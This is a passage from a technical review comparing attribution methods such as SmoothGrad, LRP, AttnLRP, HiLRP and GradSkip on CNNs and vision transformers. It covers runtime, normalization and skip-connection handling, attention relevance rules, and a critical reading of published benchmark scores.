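The noisy copies don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can handle all 50 together, and explaining one image may take much less than 50 times as long as computing a single gradient. This advantage disappears for 1,000 images, because LRP can also process 50 different images at a time. LRP then needs 20 batches of 50, and SmoothGrad needs 1,000.

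Larger batches need more memory because the computer has to store the network's layer outputs for every copy, for use in the backward pass. These outputs usually take much more memory than the copies themselves. Fifty copies of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image take about 30 megabytes at four bytes per value. Captum lets users reduce the memory needed by splitting the copies into smaller groups. Five groups of ten require the same arithmetic as one group of 50, but only about a fifth of the memory for layer outputs.

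*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for 13 attribution methods. The table gives each method's average time for one map. AttnLRP ran on only one of the study's eight networks, so its time isn't strictly comparable with the others.

| Method | Milliseconds per map |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 20.9 |
| Gradient times input | 22.1 |
| Gradient | 31.9 |
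| VarGrad | 40.4 |
| AttnLRP | 57.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 479.6 |
| RISE | 669.9 |
| Occlusion | 11,011.1 |

These figures can't reflect the work SmoothGrad requires. Averaging several gradients can't take less arithmetic than computing one, yet SmoothGrad appears to be a third faster. VarGrad uses the same kind of noisy gradients and took almost twice as long. Nishankar and colleagues ran the gradient methods with Captum but don't report how many noisy copies they used or how they batched them. At this scale, fixed delays such as loading data or starting a computation may outweigh the differences between methods. The table is useful for large gaps, such as the 11 seconds for occlusion, which hides one part of the image after another, but it isn't evidence that SmoothGrad is faster than LRP.

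### Batch normalization

Batch normalization subtracts a channel's average and rescales the result. This doesn't interfere with computing a gradient, but it can change an LRP map. Suppose a neuron has inputs of 1 and 3 with weights of 2 and −2, so its weighted sum is −4. If the channel's average is −6 and the scaling factor is 2, normalization gives 2 × (−4 + 6) = 4.

After training, the average and the scaling factor no longer change, so the user can merge them into the previous layer. The merged neuron has weights of 4 and −4 and a bias of 12. For inputs of 1 and 3, it computes 4 × 1 − 4 × 3 + 12 = 4, and its output matches that of the original pair of layers for every input. The LRP result still depends on whether the user merges them. The table shows how LRP divides a relevance of 4.

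| Treatment | First input | Second input | Not passed to the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the normalization, then LRP-0 | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| Merge, then LRP-0 | 4 | −12 | 12 |
| Normalization as its own layer, z-plus | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Merge, then z-plus | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Ignoring the normalization gives the first input a negative score, although raising that input raises the output. Treating normalization as a separate layer stops the relevance altogether under z-plus, because that layer's only input is negative. Merging the normalization into another layer avoids both errors. LRP users call this step canonization, and Pahde and colleagues studied it in 2023. It is possible only if no nonlinear step, such as a ReLU, comes between the normalization and the other layer. SmoothGrad gives the same map whether or not the layers are merged.

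### Skip connections

A block with a skip connection adds its input x to the result F(x) of its layers, so relevance has to follow two paths. If x is 10 and F(x) is −9, the output is 1, and LRP-0 multiplies the relevance by 10 on one path and by −9 on the other. Z-plus sends all the relevance along the skip connection, even though the layers removed nine tenths of the signal. A program that passed the full relevance down both paths would double the total at every block. ResNet-50 has 16 such blocks, so the total could grow 65,536-fold.

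Otsuki and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to split relevance between the two paths in ResNets while keeping the total unchanged. The ordinary backward pass doesn't need a rule for this split because it adds up the gradients from both paths.

Standard software doesn't always solve these problems. Nishankar and colleagues tried Captum's version of LRP on all eight of their networks, including ResNet-50, and it ran on none of them because each contained a type of layer that Captum didn't support. This limit is specific to Captum, since other researchers have run LRP on ResNet-50, but someone had to write the code to do so.

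### How a vision transformer uses attention

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. ViT-B/16, for example, uses 16-by-16-pixel patches, so a 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 patch tokens. The network adds one class token and uses it to compute the class scores at the end.

Attention lets the tokens exchange information. The network multiplies each token by learned weights to get three new lists, a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention score between tokens i and j measures how well the query of one matches the key of the other:

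Zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key lists. For each token i, a softmax turns the scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1. The output for token i is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ. A layer does this several times in parallel with different learned weights, and each computation is called an attention head.

The LRP rules for CNNs assume that a layer multiplies its inputs by the same weights for every image. In attention, both the weights A and the values v depend on the image, so the rules must specify how to divide relevance between them.

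### The AttnLRP rules

Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024 to extend LRP to attention. For a product of two quantities that both depend on the image, it gives half of the relevance to each. For the softmax, it uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which Nishankar and colleagues write as

R(Zᵢⱼ) = Zᵢⱼ Σₖ (∂Aᵢₖ/∂Zᵢⱼ) · R(Aᵢₖ)/Aᵢₖ

Inserting the derivative of the softmax simplifies this to

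R(Zᵢⱼ) = Zᵢⱼ (R(Aᵢⱼ) − Aᵢⱼ Σₖ R(Aᵢₖ))

Suppose a token attends to two patches with values of 5 and 10. The attention scores are 1.39 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The output is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, and its relevance is also 6. The first patch supplies 4 of this and the second 2. AttnLRP gives half of each amount to the value and half to the attention weight, so the attention weights receive 2 and 1. The softmax rule then gives the first attention score 1.39 × (2 − 0.8 × 3) = −0.55.

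| | First value | Second value | First attention score | Second attention score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4 | 2 | −1.11 | 0 | 4.89 |
| AttnLRP | 2 | 1 | −0.55 | 0 | 2.45 |
| Attention weights treated as fixed | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The negative score makes sense because more attention to the first patch would pull the average toward 5 and lower the output. The halving corrects for double counting. A 1% increase in either factor of 0.8 × 5 raises the product by 1%, so gradient times input credits the full 4 to each factor.

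But the softmax rule loses most of the relevance it receives. The attention weights had a relevance of 3, but the attention scores receive only −0.55. The rest goes to the constant term of the Taylor expansion and reaches no patch. How the rule divides relevance between the scores also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to both scores changes neither the attention weights nor the output, but it changes the scores' relevances from −0.55 and 0 to −0.95 and 0.40. Under LRP-0, the relevance of pixels also depends on which pixel value is set to zero.

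Treating the attention weights as fixed preserves the total relevance, but the map can't show why the network attended to one patch rather than another. Wróbel and colleagues make a similar choice in DAVE, arguing that the gradient of the attention weights amplifies tiny changes in the image. In one of their examples, rotating a photograph by 5 degrees and shifting it by 20 pixels sideways and 8 vertically made AttnLRP highlight different features.

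### Rules for more kinds of attention

AttnLRP's rules cover the standard attention of ViT-B/16, but many newer networks use other designs. Swin restricts attention to small windows, and PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values. EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a linear computation that takes less compute, and MaxViT alternates between local and image-wide attention. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) argue that these networks combine the same four kinds of operation in different ways, so four rules are enough.

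| Operation | Example | HiLRP rule |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by learned weights | Convolution, computing queries and keys | Gamma rule, usually with γ = 0.25 |
| Product of two quantities that depend on the image | Attention weights times values | Treat one quantity as fixed |
| Normalization | Softmax, layer normalization | Treat the divisor as fixed |
| Rearrangement | Dividing tokens into windows | Move the relevance with the tokens |

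Layer normalization, the usual form of normalization in transformers, rescales each token by an average and spread computed from that token, so one can't merge it into a neighbouring layer in advance. Without a special rule, the scores given to the inputs can fail to add up to the output. For example, if y = a₁/(a₁ + a₂) and the inputs are 3 and 1, y is 0.75. Scaling both inputs by the same factor leaves y unchanged, so gradient times input gives them 0.1875 and −0.1875, which add up to zero. Treating the divisor as a constant 4 gives them 0.75 and 0, which add up to y.

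This error is easy to miss because the program still runs normally. Nishankar and colleagues found that omitting the rule for a single type of normalization layer could reduce the total relevance to zero, yet the resulting map still had a brightest pixel and could still do well in the pointing game. They therefore added a check that stops the program if a normalization layer runs without its rule. For a new network, someone must assign each layer to one of the four kinds. Each map then takes one forward and one backward pass.

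The table compares HiLRP with SmoothGrad and AttnLRP on networks that AttnLRP's rules don't fully cover. The first three columns give pointing-game scores. The last two give the total relevance of the pixels divided by the class score, so 1 means the map conserves the score exactly.

| | Pointing, SmoothGrad | Pointing, AttnLRP | Pointing, HiLRP | Total, AttnLRP | Total, HiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
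| Swin-B | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

HiLRP located the object more often than SmoothGrad on all five. It did worse on the plain ViT-B, scoring 0.70 against SmoothGrad's 0.85. It also did worse on MobileViT, scoring 0.86 against 0.92, because that network contains operations outside the four kinds.

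HiLRP's totals are much better than AttnLRP's, but on four of the five networks more than 60% of the class score never reaches the pixels. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the loss to the gamma rule in the layers near the image. Their claim that HiLRP decomposes the prediction is true of most individual steps but too strong for the finished map. The choice of γ also remains open. On EfficientViT-B2, a value near zero made the total relevance far too large.

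They also compared the maps with estimated Shapley values for segments of 50 images. On Swin-T, a smaller Swin, the rank correlation was 0.53 for HiLRP and 0.31 for SmoothGrad. On PVT-v2 the figures were 0.53 and 0.26, and on EfficientViT-B2 they were 0.42 and 0.32. The EfficientViT-B2 gap could be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of about 0.06. Shapley values measure contribution, which gives LRP an advantage over a sensitivity map such as SmoothGrad's. Still, this is one of the few direct comparisons of the two approaches on modern transformers, and an independent group should repeat it.

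### Following the skip connections in a transformer

Transformers have skip connections as well, and Buratti and colleagues designed GradSkip to handle them. For each block, it computes the fraction β of relevance that goes through attention:

β = Σ|g · O| / (Σ|g · O| + Σ|g · I|)

Here I is the block's input, O is its output, and g is a rescaled gradient. The remaining fraction, 1 − β, stays with the same patch. GradSkip also gives more weight to attention heads that strongly influence the class score or that concentrate on few patches.

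Buratti and colleagues say that when a block barely changes its input, it sends most of its relevance along the skip connection. But if O is the block's full output, a block that changes nothing has O = I. The formula then gives β = ½, so half of the relevance still goes through attention.

GradSkip also differs from LRP in what its scores mean. It starts from absolute values, so it can't show evidence against a class. It rescales the relevance after every layer to keep the total at 1, rather than at the class score. It scores whole patches rather than pixels.

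Buratti and colleagues tested it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The insertion–deletion score in the table combines the two tests, and higher is better. The result shown used the average colour as the fill. MUTEX, the strongest competitor, uses the attention weights to choose which parts of the image to hide.

| | Insertion–deletion, ViT-Base | Pointing, ViT-Base | Pointing, DeiT-Base | Billions of operations per map |
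|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.868 | 0.831 | 69.4 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.861 | 0.837 | 1,002.6 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.484 | 0.472 | 67.2 |

GradSkip matches MUTEX with a fourteenth of the arithmetic, and does much better than AttnLRP with about the same amount. It isn't clear how much the treatment of skip connections contributes to this, because the tests of individual components varied the weighting of the attention heads. Using only one of the two weighting criteria lowered the insertion–deletion score to 0.33 or 0.35. Buratti and colleagues also tuned GradSkip's settings on ImageNet validation images, the same collection they took the test photographs from, though they tuned the competing methods too.

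### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The widest comparison is the 2026 benchmark in which Nishankar and colleagues timed the 13 methods. It covers ResNet-50 and seven transformers: ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2 and two sizes of EfficientViT. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects, and explained the class each network predicted. SmoothGrad ran on all eight networks, but AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16 because its published rules don't cover the others.

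Nishankar and colleagues used a box around each object for the pointing game. The boxes are large, so a random point scores 0.61. Lower max-sensitivity means a steadier map.

| | Pointing, ViT-B/16 | Max-sensitivity, ViT-B/16 | Pointing, ResNet-50 | Max-sensitivity, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.699 | 0.97 | 0.242 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.926 | not run | not run |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 2.692 | 0.82 | 0.770 |
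| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.939 | 0.98 | 0.273 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.186 | 0.82 | 0.327 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.090 | not run | not run |

SmoothGrad and AttnLRP locate the object almost equally well on ViT-B/16. Their scores differ by 0.02, or 20 images in 1,000, which is far less than AttnLRP's own scores vary between papers. The HiLRP paper reports 0.78 for AttnLRP on ViT-B, and Buratti and colleagues report 0.48 on ViT-Base. SmoothGrad's map is somewhat steadier than AttnLRP's. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, is steadiest of all, but it locates the object barely better than a random point.

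SmoothGrad's improvement over the plain gradient is more convincing because it appears on every network. SmoothGrad scored higher in the pointing game on all eight, and its max-sensitivity was roughly a quarter to half of the gradient's. Among the 11 methods that ran on every network, it had the best average rank in the pointing game, and its lead over the gradient and gradient times input was statistically significant.

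Nishankar and colleagues found more modest results on a stricter measure, the share of each map that falls inside the object's exact outline. A random map scores 18%. On ViT-B/16, SmoothGrad scored 40% and the gradient 30%. On ResNet-50, they scored 46% and 44%. On MobileViT-v2, SmoothGrad did slightly worse than the gradient. The researchers did not compute this measure for AttnLRP.

The benchmark took the absolute value of every map before measuring it. This suits SmoothGrad, but it removes AttnLRP's distinction between evidence for and against the class, so a pixel that counts strongly against the predicted class becomes one of the brightest in the map. The benchmark therefore didn't test AttnLRP the way its developers intended it to be used.

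The number of images is also uncertain. The HiLRP paper, which has the same first author, says it compared all the methods on 100 images. Yet the two papers report identical pointing scores for ten methods on all eight networks. In the benchmark, all 33 scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and the smaller EfficientViT are multiples of 0.02. A sample of 50 images would produce this pattern, but a sample of 1,000 would be very unlikely to. If some of the scores do come from 50 or 100 images, differences of a few hundredths mean little. Nishankar and colleagues also used only one seed for the methods that rely on random numbers, so the results don't show how much SmoothGrad varies from run to run.

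### When a faithfulness score measures nothing

The methods did not differ clearly on the benchmark's faithfulness correlation. Their averages ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, and a test for any consistent difference between methods gave p = 0.57, so differences at least this large would appear by chance more than half the time.

The settings probably explain much of this. For each image, Nishankar and colleagues hid 20 random sets of 224 input values. Each set covered less than half a percent of the image, and such scattered gaps may hardly affect the class score. A correlation calculated from 20 unrelated pairs of numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.23. The scores for individual images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, which is what chance would give. Taking absolute values adds to the problem, because hiding evidence against a class raises the score, although the map predicts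 a fall. Nishankar and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to these settings, and the result doesn't show that the methods are equally faithful.

The faithfulness estimate, a related measure that hides 448 values at a time, varied more. The plain gradient beat SmoothGrad on six of the eight networks, with the largest gap on MaxViT-S (0.307 against −0.328). The overall differences between methods fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of measures tested (p = 0.055). SmoothGrad therefore did well on the benchmark's measures of location and stability, but not on its measures of faithfulness.

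### Rankings that don't carry over

As in the tests on synthetic birds, the ranking of the methods changed from network to network. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by their pointing scores on each network and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of networks. The correlation averaged 0.35 and was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT.

Grad-CAM's score varied widely between networks. It was 0.98 on ResNet-50 and 1.00 on Swin-B, but 0.55 on the larger EfficientViT, which is worse than a random point. SmoothGrad was more consistent, with scores from 0.70 on MaxViT-S to 0.97 on ResNet-50. The networks differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million weights and biases, so the type of attention may not be the only reason the scores changed.

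Most of the evidence for LRP comes from CNNs such as VGG-16, and LRP uses different rules for transformers. A hospital whose classifier is a transformer therefore can't assume that LRP's results on VGG-16 apply to AttnLRP or HiLRP. SmoothGrad uses the same formula on both kinds of network, but its results also varied between networks, so the hospital would have to test either method on its own classifier.
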